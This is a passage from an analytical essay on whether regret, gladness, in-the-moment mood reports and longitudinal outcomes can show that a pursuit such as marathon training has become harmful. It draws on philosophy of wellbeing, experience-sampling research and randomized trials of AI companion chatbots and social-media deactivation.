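The parallel principle for beliefs is plausible. Someone who knows that good evidence will convince her tomorrow has reason to be convinced today, because beliefs should be true and the truth won't change overnight. Harman argues that preferences are different, because what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom one loves, and whom one loves can change.

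Suppose the girl has the child and thinks it over ten years later. She can admit that waiting would have spared her a great deal of strain and that she would have loved a later child as much. But she loves the child she has, who wouldn't exist if she had waited, and she doesn't wish that she had. Harman considers this entirely reasonable. At fourteen, though, she had no child to love, so nothing made it reasonable to prefer his existence to a better start in life. Her gladness at twenty-four therefore doesn't show that she chose well, even though it involves no mistake.

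One might offer a simpler objection to the reasoning, which is that she would also have been glad if she had waited, so her gladness supports both choices. Harman agrees that this is a flaw but denies that it fully explains why the reasoning fails. People tend to think that when they would be glad either way, either choice is reasonable, but conceiving at fourteen is not a reasonable choice.

Asking which choice would make someone gladder does not help either. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and is barely managing to combine raising them with her career. A fifth would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. Yet she would be more intensely glad of a fifth child than of having stopped at four, because people rarely feel as strongly about a prudent choice as they do about someone they love.

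*Précis of The View from Here* (Wallace, 2016) gives a more general account of why such people feel no regret. Wallace defines "all-in regret" as a preference, on balance, that things had gone otherwise, and affirmation as the opposite preference. He argues that people who are deeply attached to a person, or to a project that gives their life meaning, are committed to affirming whatever was necessary for that person or project to exist. The young mother therefore cannot feel all-in regret about conceiving her child, but this does not justify her decision after the fact.

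Wallace's account helps with the case of the injured runner who is glad she trained. Suppose she met her closest friends in her club's marathon group. She cannot easily wish she had never trained for a marathon, because that would mean wishing away the friendships. But the friendships depended on her joining the group, not on her increasing her training from 90 to 115 km a week. She can therefore affirm the year as a whole and still regret the extra 25 km. Asking only whether she is glad she trained would miss that regret.

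Jones (2017), in *Regret and Affirmation*, doubts that attachment commits people to as much as Wallace thinks. Loving someone gives us reason to be glad that person exists, but in her view it gives no reason to approve of the history that produced them. People may also regret something in some respects and not in others, without judging it as a whole. If Jones is right, attachment need not rule out regret, though how often it does is a question for psychologists.

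It also matters whether one asks about regret or about which choice would have been better. Harman and Wallace use "regret" for a wish that things had gone differently, and a person can lack that wish while still judging that another choice would have been better. The young mother could say that waiting would have been better for her and also that she doesn't wish she had waited. Her judgment that waiting would have been better is the better guide to harm.

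These arguments weaken gladness as evidence of no harm more than they weaken regret as evidence of harm. Harman considers the reverse case, in which someone reasonably regrets a choice that was best in every way she should care about, but leaves open whether such a case exists. She doubts that someone could reasonably regret even an action that led to her own torture, if the torture were needed to save her child's life.

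### Regret whichever life one leads

The reasons to doubt regret are stronger when people's preferences depend on what they choose. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes someone who would adopt demanding ideals of marriage if they married, and would then prefer to be single. If they stayed single, they would have looser standards and prefer to be married. They would regret either choice. If regret proved that a choice was worse than the alternative, each life would be worse than the other, which is impossible.

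Regret mixes how a person feels about the life she is leading with how she ranks it against another. Bykvist uses a grid to separate the two. The grid below applies one of his cases to the runner, using his numbers. A positive number means she favours a life, a negative number means she disfavours it, and zero means she is indifferent.

| Her situation | Her attitude to the running life | Her attitude to the life without it |
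|---|---:|---:|
| She runs | 6 | 8 |
| She does not run | −2 | 0 |

If she runs, she will rate not running at 8 and running at 6, so she will wish she hadn't run. If she doesn't run, she will rate not running at 0 and running at −2, so she will be glad she didn't. Either way, she would prefer the life without running. Yet she would view the running life favourably while leading it, and would be indifferent to the life without running while leading that one.

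Bykvist concludes that the running life is better for her. He compares her attitude to each life while she is leading it, which is 6 for the running life and 0 for the other, and gives no weight to how she would feel about a life she never led. On this view, the runner who succeeds and later regrets the pursuit may have chosen well.

One could object that her regret is itself unpleasant and should count against the running life. Bykvist answers that the 6 already includes her regret, because the number measures her attitude to that life as a whole. Subtracting something for regret would count it twice.

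His conclusion depends on some large simplifications. He assumes that her attitudes stay the same throughout each life, which sets aside any conflict between the runner's attitudes in January and in October. He also assumes that her preferences are already rational and autonomous. Without that assumption, a fox who had learned to love going hungry would count as doing well. His conclusion also requires that the strength of attitudes can be compared across lives. Bykvist points out that people make similar comparisons all the time, such as saying that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath.

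### Repairing the argument

A defender of the argument could count only the regret that a person would feel if she were fully informed. Murphy (1999) reports a consensus among defenders of desire theories of wellbeing that what matters is what people would want in some ideal situation, not what they actually want. In the philosopher Richard Brandt's version, as MIT OpenCourseWare summarises it, a desire is rational if it would survive ideally vivid exposure to all the relevant available information. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, discusses Brandt's example of an academic who is appalled at the thought of leaving Harvard. Brandt thinks the practical problem would be solved if the academic found that the basic reason for staying was irrational.

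Brandt's test would discount regret that depends on an idealized picture of the easier summer, and gladness that depends on not having thought about walking with a bad hip at sixty. But the test relies on how the runner would feel with full information, instead of the feeling she can report. Nobody can observe that informed feeling, because nobody can give her full information about a summer that never happened. Information also wouldn't always change how a person feels, since the young mother already knows the relevant facts and is still glad.

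Bykvist adds that full information need not bring a person's possible selves into agreement, because what each would want still depends on their character. It would remove some desires. For example, someone who wants to be married only for as long as they still want to be will lose the desire on learning that it would fade. But someone who wants to be honest in old age, as an ideal, wants this even if they will have stopped caring about honesty by then. We could define idealized preferences as always being for what is objectively good, but then we would need to know what is good before consulting anyone's preferences.

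Another way to fix the test is to require the earlier and later selves to agree. This stops the landowner from overruling the young socialist, but it doesn't settle either of the runner's two endings. In January she would have endorsed the successful race that she regrets in October, and she would probably have refused the hip injury that she later accepts. Agreement can also be misleading. A fourteen-year-old who longs for a baby, has one, and is glad of him ten years later endorses her choice at both ages, but it may still have been a bad one.

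The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes weighing the values of past, present and future selves against each other instead of requiring them to agree. That would produce a verdict, but someone has to choose the weights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul also objects that this treats a person's future selves as if they were other people.

Harman's own, more modest solution is that being glad of a choice is usually a sign that it was a good one, because the same fact often explains both. A person who stays in to finish a paper is glad the next day because finishing it was better than going to the cinema. But gladness is no longer a sign of a good choice if it is unreasonable or rests on misleading evidence, if it comes from attachment to someone, or if the person cannot identify with the person she would have become had she chosen differently. Harman lists these exceptions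 for gladness, but similar ones plausibly apply to regret.

This gives sensible results for both runners, provided we know their reasons. If the injured runner is glad because of her friends, her gladness shows little about whether the extra mileage harmed her. If she is glad because a surgeon has told her that the hip would have failed anyway, it is good evidence that the mileage did little harm. If the successful runner regrets the breakfasts she missed, and her sister mattered to her just as much in January, her regret deserves considerable weight. It deserves much less if she has since joined friends who think racing is vain.

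The drawback of this approach is that regret alone can no longer establish whether a pursuit was harmful, and in some groups it may hardly help. Suppose again that running has become harmful for 20 percent of runners, but that most have formed close friendships through it. If 12 percent of the harmed runners and 8 percent of the others say they regret their training, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5. A runner's regret would raise the probability of harm from 20 to 27 percent, and its absence would lower it to 19 percent.

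A better test would need evidence of how each runner's life was going that did not depend on her later view of it. If Bykvist is right, the most relevant evidence is how she felt about her life at the time. Asking her in October may be too late if Bailey is right.

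## Experience sampling: asking people in the moment

In experience sampling, the runner answers questions during the summer itself, so the result of the race cannot affect her answers. But each answer describes only how she feels at one moment, such as miserable at four o'clock on a Tuesday, whereas Bykvist's numbers represent a person's attitude to their life as a whole.

### How it works

The runner's phone sounds at a moment she did not choose. She stops, answers a few questions about how things are now or were in the past half hour, and goes back to what she was doing. Studies typically send six prompts a day for seven days, according to a meta-analysis of 477 articles by Wrzus and Neubauer that *Study Features and Response Compliance in Ecological Momentary Assessment Research* summarises. ("Ecological momentary assessment" is another name for the method.)

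If people could choose when to answer, they would choose convenient moments, so researchers often divide the day into blocks and prompt them at a random minute in each. Researchers can also prompt people after an event, such as the end of a run. The runner's assistant would need prompts after each run to learn what running is like for her, and random prompts to learn how it affects the rest of her day.

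To detect a reversal, the assistant would have to ask about at least four things: how much she wants to run, how much she likes it, her mood, and whether running is getting in the way of something else that matters to her. It could ask "How strong is your urge to run right now?" to measure wanting and "How much did you enjoy the run you just finished?" to measure liking. Wanting and liking need separate questions because she could answer "How do you feel about running?" with either in mind.

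The simplest way to compare people with their own baseline is person-mean centring, which subtracts each person's average from each of their answers. To study trends, researchers often fit a mixed-effects model, in which person i's answer at time t is

(b₀ + u₀ᵢ) + (b₁ + u₁ᵢ)t + noise.

Here b₀ and b₁ are the group's average starting level and rate of change, and the two u terms are the person's differences from those averages. When someone has given few or erratic answers, the model pulls their estimated rate of change towards the group's.

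Suppose the runner gets seven prompts a day, answers 39 of the week's 49, and rates her mood from 0 to 100, and her ratings have a standard deviation of 20. If the answers were independent, her weekly average would have a standard error of 3.2 points, and the difference between two weekly averages would have to reach about 9 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95 percent level. With one answer a day, it would have to reach 21. Moods carry over from one prompt to the next, so the real thresholds are higher.

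### Moments and memories

Psychologists have found that people's memory of an episode depends heavily on its most intense moment and on how it ended, and rather little on how long it lasted, so it is not an average of the moments that made up the episode. In a 1993 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, people held a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for another half minute while the water warmed slightly. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and some more.

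The same applies to running. Suppose the runner would rate her enjoyment of a long run at 3 out of 10 at nine points along the way and at 9 as she finishes. The average is 3.6, but the peak and the end are both 9, so she may well remember the morning as wonderful. A finish under three hours could likewise make her remember the whole year as better than it was, while an injury in the last week of a summer she mostly enjoyed could make her remember it as worse.

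Researchers take the trouble to collect momentary reports because they reduce this kind of error. Memories still matter, since a person lives with them for years and may reasonably care about them. But they are a poor way to find out when the running stopped being enjoyable, because they preserve so little of the order in which things happened.

### Everyday desires

*Everyday Temptations* (Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues, 2012) brought experience sampling to the study of desire and self-control. The researchers gave handheld devices to adults in and around Würzburg, Germany, most of them students, and sent them seven signals a day for a week. At each signal, participants reported whether they had a desire now or had had one in the last half hour. If so, they said what it was for, rated its strength from 0 to 7 and its conflict with their other goals from 0 to 4, and reported whether they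 had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it. The 205 people with usable data answered 92.2 percent of signals and reported 7,827 desires.

Participants rated most of their desires (53.2 percent) as not conflicting with any goal. They acted on about 70 percent of the desires they did not resist and about 17 percent of those they did. Resistance failed more often when the desire was strong.

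The most useful result for detecting harm is that the strength of a desire was unrelated to how much it conflicted with the person's goals, with a correlation of 0.0003. *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist* reports that, in the same data, desires for tobacco and alcohol were the weakest on average, and those for sleep and sex the strongest. A strong urge to run is therefore not evidence that running has become harmful, and the assistant has to ask about conflict separately.

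It would also have to ask whether the running conflicts with everything else the runner cares about, because in a reversal the goal itself is suspect. Hofmann and colleagues instead asked whether a passing desire conflicted with a goal. Applied to the runner, their question would make the marathon the goal and a wish to stay in bed the temptation, and each morning she slept in would count as a failure of self-control.

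Some people report more conflict than others whatever they are doing. Hofmann and colleagues estimated average conflict at 1.22 for people one standard deviation above the mean on perfectionism and 1.01 for people one standard deviation below it. People with high self-control reported less conflict but were no better at resisting desires. In *Beyond Resistance*, Wenzel (2026) contrasts this finding with the common view that disciplined people are unusually good at resisting. A perfectionist runner might report conflict all year even though running has not become harmful to her. Comparing her answers with her own earlier ones controls for this difference between people, but not for the effect of a bad month at work.

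### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking AI

Kirk and colleagues came closer to following one desire over time, which Hofmann and colleagues did not do. Their experiment also varied the thing people might come to want. They recruited 2,028 UK adults, representative of the census, to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of the model, from cold and formal to warm, self-disclosing and eager for a relationship, by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity. They randomized which version each person got, whether the person discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had one session and answered questions again about a month later.

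Participants rated the model after every conversation and answered questions about attachment each Friday. Because these ratings were tied to scheduled events, they do not sample the rest of the day as random prompts would. The table compares the two warmer versions of the model with the two colder ones over the four weeks. Differences are in points on 100-point scales, except in the last two rows, which are in standard deviations (SD).

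| Outcome | Warmer minus colder |
|---|---:|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
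| How conscious AI seems | +11.0 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health | +0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) |

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at the moderately warm setting, and the warmest version put some people off. Memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes.

In the first session, the warmer versions led the colder ones by 11 points on engagement, but by the twentieth the lead was 4. People tiring of warmth accounted for only about half of this drop. Ratings of the warmer versions fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the colder ones rose by 0.19 points a session. Conversations with the warmer versions also lifted people's mood less over time.

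Kirk and colleagues measure wanting by participants' sadness at the end of the week's conversations, which they call separation distress. This sadness moved the other way, rising by 1.92 points a week across all versions and more steeply for the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI altogether. With four weekly ratings, a jump of 6.4 points in the last week and no change before it would produce the same fitted slope. The average trend may therefore owe more to the study ending than to a steady increase in wanting. But the study ended for everyone, so its ending alone cannot explain the steeper rise with the warmer versions. Sadness is also only a proxy for wanting, since a person can be sorry to see something end without wanting to go back to it.

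Kirk and colleagues therefore added a test of behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish at once. Pay was fixed, so people who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money. After a month of conversations, 44 percent said goodbye. The odds were twice those after a single session, which implies that about 28 percent did so in that group. People who said goodbye had reported more separation distress than those who did not (65.6 points against 35.9). But on average the warmer versions of the AI did not get significantly more goodbyes than the colder ones, because the coldest version also got many. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8 percent felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5 percent for the others. Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity,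 and participants were not randomly assigned to the month or the single session.

The last two rows of the table matter most for desire reversal. Four weeks with a warmer AI made no detectable difference to emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing combined) or social health (loneliness and social connection combined). The intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but small average effects over that period. However, people who talked about personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who talked about policy. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the personal group missed a benefit rather than being directly harmed, since it did no worse than people who had had a single session, while the policy group did better. The comparison with the single-session group was not randomised either.

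The growing gap between wanting and liking could still be an early stage of harm that takes more than a month to appear. Only a longer study could show whether it is.

### Four profiles

An assistant deals with one person at a time, so it would be more useful to know which participants had begun to want the AI more and like it less. Kirk and colleagues sorted participants into four groups.

| | Wanting rises | Wanting falls |
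|---|---:|---:|
| Liking rises | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking falls | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They describe the 23.0 percent of participants whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signals of dependency formation. Overall, wanting rose in 68.2 percent of participants and liking fell in 41.1 percent. If these changes were independent, about 28 percent (0.682 × 0.411) would show both by chance. The actual share is lower because wanting and liking tended to move together. The size of the group is therefore not evidence that a separate process of dependency was at work in its members.

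The way Kirk and colleagues sorted people makes the problem worse. They fitted one mixed-effects model to liking, with up to 20 daily ratings per person, and another to separation distress, with four weekly ratings per person. They then sorted people only by whether each slope was positive or negative. Someone whose liking slipped by a point over the month is grouped with someone who came to detest the conversations and could not stop. The model also pulls uncertain slopes towards the average slope across participants, which was positive for distress, so a person whose four ratings showed no clear trend would tend to count as wanting more.

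The comparison between randomised groups is still valid because noise and the sorting rule affect people with warm and cold versions alike, so a difference in how many end up in the group should come from the AI. Kirk and colleagues found one extra case for every 23 people who had a warmer version instead of a colder one. Together with their odds ratio of 1.28, that implies a rise from about 21 to 25 percent. Their test was one-sided, with a p-value of 0.025, so a two-sided 95 percent interval would just about reach zero. The evidence is firmer for people who had both a warmer version and personal conversations, with one extra case for every 11 people compared with those who had a colder version and talked about policy.

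Even if the effect is exactly as estimated, the profile can't identify who was affected. Of every 25 people who show it after using a warmer version, about 21 would probably also have shown it with a colder one. A company could use the result to decide how warm its model should be, but an assistant would usually have no basis for telling a user "you are becoming dependent" from two slopes alone.

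### Missed prompts

Experience sampling depends on people answering the prompts. Perski (2022) reviewed 633 studies of health behaviour and found that participants answered 81.4 percent of prompts on average. For children and adolescents, *Readdressing the Ongoing Challenge of Missing Data in Youth Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Drexl, 2025) reports that participants answer 72 percent of prompts and that only 67 percent of those invited agree to take part. Together, these rates suggest that researchers get fewer than half the answers they would if everyone invited took part and answered every prompt. *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults* reports a rate of 63.4 percent in a nine-day study of 626 European adults, with fewer answers at weekends. Published rates can also overstate how often people answer. Of the 48 studies in *Participant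 Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment in Movement Behavior Research*, 13 dropped some participants from their analyses, often for answering too little.

A reversal may take months to develop, and people tire of questions sooner. In *Compliance Trends in a 14-Week Ecological Momentary Assessment Study*, which followed student drinkers, the response rate fell from 88.9 to 70 percent. *Use of Electronic Ecological Momentary Assessment Methodologies* describes a study in which the rate fell from 40.1 percent in the first week to 19.1 percent in the third. Asking once a day helps, since the review of movement studies found average response rates of 91 percent for daily diaries and 77 percent for several prompts a day. But a runner who answers every evening has to remember her day, which brings back some of the error that the method was meant to avoid.

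Missed prompts distort the results most when they depend on how the person feels. Suppose the runner feels bad at 40 percent of moments in May and 60 percent in July. When she feels fine, she answers 80 percent of prompts in both months, but when she feels bad, she answers half in May and only a quarter in July. The share of bad moments in her answers then rises only from 29 to 32 percent, so the assistant detects little of the decline.

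It is not yet clear whether real gaps behave like this. *Never miss a beep* (Reiter and Schoedel, 2023) used more than 25,000 observations from 592 people to successfully predict who would answer which prompt, so the gaps were not random. But *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation* found that psychotherapy patients were no more likely to miss a prompt after reporting suicidal thoughts or a feeling of being trapped. That is reassuring, but it tests distress at an earlier prompt, and nobody knows how people felt at the one they missed. The runner can also hardly answer while running, so the more she trains, the more of her day goes unsampled.

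### Careless answers and shifting scales

People who do answer may stop thinking about their answers. Stone (2026), in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, describes data from 706 American adults whose answering time fell by 32 percent over a week. Some of that drop is a harmless effect of practice. But in another study, the share of answers given too fast to have been thought through rose from 3 to 8 percent over 49 prompts. In interviews after a study lasting many months, participants described drifting towards neutral answers. If the runner's ratings of mood and enjoyment settle in the middle of the scale by August, an assistant could easily misread them, because she may have lost her pleasure in running or may be bored with the questionnaire. A few questions unrelated to running would help it tell which, because boredom should flatten those answers too.

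Stone describes recalibration, in which an intense experience changes what people take the top of a scale to mean. After the worst race of her life, the runner may give a 6 to exhaustion that she would once have called an 8. Several studies have also found that people report more negative feelings in their first few answers than in later ones for no apparent reason, an effect called initial elevation, although the evidence conflicts. Both errors would make a worsening summer look better than it was. Leaving the first several days out of her baseline would reduce the second error.

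Researchers can rarely check reports of feelings against another measure, but they can check reports of behaviour. *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior* compared people's reports of their activity with readings from a motion sensor. The gap between the two changed over time under one way of scheduling and wording the questions but showed no detectable change under another, so good design can probably limit the drift. A watch cannot simply replace the questions about feelings, however, because Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues found in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* that most students' reports of stress barely matched their watches' readings.

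### Questions that change the state

Asking someone several times a day whether she is enjoying her running may make her enjoy it less. Psychologists call such effects measurement reactivity. In *A Mixed-Method Investigation Into Measurement Reactivity* (2023), students' positive mood fell during the study, and some said in interviews that the questions had changed their feelings and thoughts. An assistant that saw the same fall in the runner's mood might mistakenly attribute it to the marathon.

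It is less clear whether the questions caused the fall. The researchers randomly varied how many prompts and how many questions students received. If the questions were lowering students' mood, more of them should have lowered it further, but varying the numbers had inconsistent effects. Mood might have fallen because exams were approaching. *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment* similarly found that people became clearer about their own emotions over the study, however often the researchers prompted them. For physical activity, Arigo (2026) found no pattern of reactivity that met the study's criteria for significance.

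If answering questions makes people clearer about what they feel, the runner may notice in June what she would otherwise have noticed in September. That would help her, but it would make her ratings harder to interpret, since a sudden run of low ratings could mean that her experience had got worse or that she had started paying attention to it. A simple check is to pause the prompts in randomly chosen weeks and see whether other evidence, such as how often she skips training, changes when they stop.

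### False alarms from hard training

The hardest errors to avoid come from answers that are prompt, careful and true. A runner in a heavy block of marathon training may feel tired and irritable, dread Thursday's intervals and resent the time they take, even though the training is good for her. She enjoys individual runs less but wants the result at least as much as before. Kirk and colleagues' rule would place her in the group with signs of dependency.

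Part of the remedy is to ask about the urge to run instead of the declared goal, which should stay the same through a hard week. A question such as "How would you feel if you had to skip tomorrow's run?" gets closer to that urge. A tired runner with a sensible goal will often be relieved. The assistant has more reason to worry about a runner who panics at the idea of a day off and takes little pleasure in the runs themselves.

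Timing also helps, because training plans usually alternate hard weeks with easier ones, when the strain of useful training should lift. Suppose running has become harmful for 20 percent of a group of runners. In the hardest week, 60 percent of those runners report low mood on most days, as do 45 percent of the others. The likelihood ratio is only 1.3, so such a report raises the probability of harm from 20 to 25 percent. In the following easy week, the figures are 50 and 15 percent, so the ratio is 3.3 and the probability rises from 20 to 45 percent. These numbers are invented, but the same question can be much more informative in one week than in another. The assistant should compare each easy week with earlier easy weeks, not with the hard week just before it.

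The assistant should also not react to every dip in the ratings. If it tests for a change each week and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time, a runner whose life is going steadily well has a 79 percent chance of setting off at least one alarm in 30 weeks, assuming the weeks are independent. Requiring low ratings in two successive easy weeks would remove most of those alarms. But on a plan with one easy week in four, a runner whose training really had become harmful would train for another month before the assistant raised the matter.

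## Following outcomes over months and years

By September, the runner might have taken eleven sick days, compared with four the year before, received a poor review at work and cancelled on her friends most Fridays. Longitudinal records like these measure whether she is worse off more directly than a mood rating does, because health, work and friendship are part of how well her life is going. But they take a long time to collect, and a decline during her training doesn't show that the training caused it.

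### Change compared with what would have happened

Let Y₀ be an outcome, such as life satisfaction from 0 to 10, when her mileage passes 90 km a week in May. Let Y₁ be the same outcome in September, and let Y₁* be what it would have been in September if she had stayed at 90 km. Then

Y₁ − Y₀ = (Y₁ − Y₁*) + (Y₁* − Y₀).

The left side is the change an assistant can observe. The first bracket is the effect of the extra running, which is the signal, and the second is the change that would have happened anyway. If her satisfaction falls from 7 to 6, but a new manager would have lowered it to 6 anyway, the extra running has done no harm. If her satisfaction stays at 7 when a promotion would have raised it to 8, the running has kept it a point lower, although the record shows no decline.

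The same arithmetic applies to her savings, sick days and evenings with friends. An assistant can record all of these for years, with some loss of her privacy, and still be unable to determine Y₁*.

### Declines with other causes

People often take something up because their lives are already going badly. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Greater social use of chatbots predicted more emotional isolation later, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

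A third factor, called a confounder, can also cause both the pursuit and the decline. According to PsyPost, breakups, an obvious candidate, tended in this study to precede a loss of connection but not greater chatbot use, so they can't easily explain a link between loneliness and chatbot use. Researchers can check only the causes they thought to measure. The runner may have raised her mileage in May because her job had become miserable, in which case the job would explain both the running and the poor review.

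Extreme scores also tend to move back towards the average without intervention, because part of any extreme score is luck or a passing phase. If two readings a year apart have a correlation of r, someone who starts z standard deviations from the mean will on average be rz from it a year later. With r = 0.6, someone 1.5 standard deviations below the mean will on average recover to 0.9 below it. Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, describes a study in which severely lonely students in China became less lonely over five months of talking to the companion chatbot Replika. A group chosen for severe loneliness would probably have improved somewhat anyway. But loneliness fell further among the students who used Replika than among those who did not, which is better evidence that the chatbot helped.

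This drift can also make a good pursuit look harmful, because people may set ambitious goals when things are going unusually well. If the runner first wrote to the assistant after an autumn that put her one standard deviation above the mean, the same correlation implies an average fall of 0.4 standard deviations over the next year, whether or not she ran.

Long studies lose participants, and those who leave differ from those who stay. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters, but only 439 of them responded again about a year later. The odds of returning were about 27 percent lower for each standard deviation of higher wellbeing at the start, and about 37 percent lower for each standard deviation of more intensive use.

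Suppose 100 users rate their lives at 7 and another 100 rate theirs at 5, and nobody's rating changes during the year. If only 30 of the happier group and 45 of the others answer again, the average falls from 6.0 to 5.8. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they could measure between users who answered again and those who didn't, but nobody can correct fully for unmeasured differences. An assistant following one person faces a similar problem, since the runner may stop logging her evenings out in the months when she has few.

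Finally, people get used to changes. Joining the club may have lifted the runner's satisfaction from 6 to 7.5 for a few months before it settled at 6.5. An assistant that took the peak as its baseline would record a one-point drop, although she is still half a point more satisfied than before she joined. She may also get used to harm. A year after damaging her hip, she might rate her life at 7 again and still be unable to run for a bus. Theories of wellbeing disagree about whether she is then worse off, but a system that tracks only satisfaction would miss the lasting injury. It should also track something that doesn't adjust with her expectations, such as how far she can walk without pain.

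### Assigned use and chosen use

Random assignment deals with most of these problems, because it makes groups alike on average in everything except the treatment. For the 2025 MIT and OpenAI trial *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The assigned conditions made no significant difference to loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

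However, people who used the chatbot more ended up with worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Because people chose how much to use it, this finding has the same weaknesses as a survey. For example, lonelier people may simply have talked more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether four weeks of use did harm on average.

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports a trial that asked people to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while a control group carried on as usual. Compared with the control group, those assigned to the conversations became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, reported more depressive feelings and ate more dinners alone. According to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the trial included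 12,365 French adults, and those assigned to the conversations found them pleasant.

So daily conversations with an AI can leave people worse off, on average, even while they enjoy them. The participants had not asked for these conversations, though, and people who seek them out might benefit more or be at greater risk.

Smaller trials could easily have missed such an effect. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomised 183 people and found no significant effect on social health after three weeks. With n people split into two equal groups, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 2/√n standard deviations, or 0.15 for this trial. A trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 2.8 standard errors. With 183 people, that is about 0.4 standard deviations, and effects below about 0.3 would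 be missed more often than not, unless adjusting for people's starting scores makes the trial much more precise. With 12,365 people, an effect of 0.05 is enough for the same 80 percent chance. Kirk and colleagues' trial was large enough to detect small effects and found no difference in psychosocial health, but it compared warmer AI with colder AI and had no group without AI.

All of these trials lasted about a month or less. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a longer one, which ran for 12 weeks with university students in psychological distress. Those who used a conversational AI platform had lower anxiety at the end than those in face-to-face group therapy, and the researchers reassessed everyone three months later. The trial suggests that longer experiments are feasible, but using a treatment tool for a term is different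 from talking to a companion every evening because you like it.

The year-long evidence on companion chatbots is observational. Zhang and colleagues found that people who kept up intensive use, companionship or self-disclosure had lower wellbeing. In their statistical model, less time with other people accounted for most of this association. The indirect associations, through time with people, were small, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. The second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing at the same time, so the order in which they changed is unclear. Unhappy people may have withdrawn from their friends before turning to the chatbot.

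### Taking something away

Experiments can also have people stop something they already do. This comes closer to testing for desire reversal, since the definition concerns the effect of continuing. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the two largest experiments of this kind, run before the 2020 US election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid 27 percent of participants to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the rest to deactivate for only the first week. Participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with positive numbers meaning an improvement.

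| Outcome | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---:|---:|
| Overall emotional state | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Happiness | 0.064 | 0.044 |
| Depression | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| Anxiety | 0.028 | 0.024 |

After Allcott and colleagues adjusted for the many outcomes they tested, the overall Instagram effect missed the threshold they had set in advance. Both effects are small. Leaving Facebook would move a typical user from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile of emotional state. By comparison, psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by 0.27 standard deviations on average. Fewer than 1% of invited people completed the experiment, and all of them had agreed to leave for $25 a week. The sample therefore probably excludes people who couldn't bring themselves to leave, who may be the ones most harmed.

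The control groups felt 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations worse around the election than they had at the start. These figures suggest that a typical person who stayed off Facebook also felt slightly worse by the end, but better than if they had stayed on it. A study that tracked only the people who left would therefore have missed the benefit.

The effect of giving up a pursuit also depends on what replaces it. According to phone records for some participants, people spent about three quarters of the time they saved by leaving Facebook on other apps, and all of the time they saved by leaving Instagram. The experiments therefore compared Instagram mostly with TikTok, YouTube, web browsing and similar activities, and hardly at all with time offline. Cutting 25 km a week would do the runner less good if she spent the hours worrying about work than if she spent them with her sister.

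Allcott and colleagues then worked out what they would have concluded from the same data without randomising. They compared people who used the platforms to different degrees, adjusting for other differences, and followed changes within the same people over time. Both methods gave biased estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign, and the direction of the bias was unpredictable. An assistant would by default follow changes within one person, so its estimates could be biased in the same way, and it couldn't correct them by always adjusting in the same direction.

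### Averages and individuals

An average effect of 0.06 standard deviations could mean that every user gained 0.06, or that a fifth gained 0.70 and everyone else lost 0.10. An experiment can't directly distinguish these possibilities, because nobody is in both the treatment and control groups at once.

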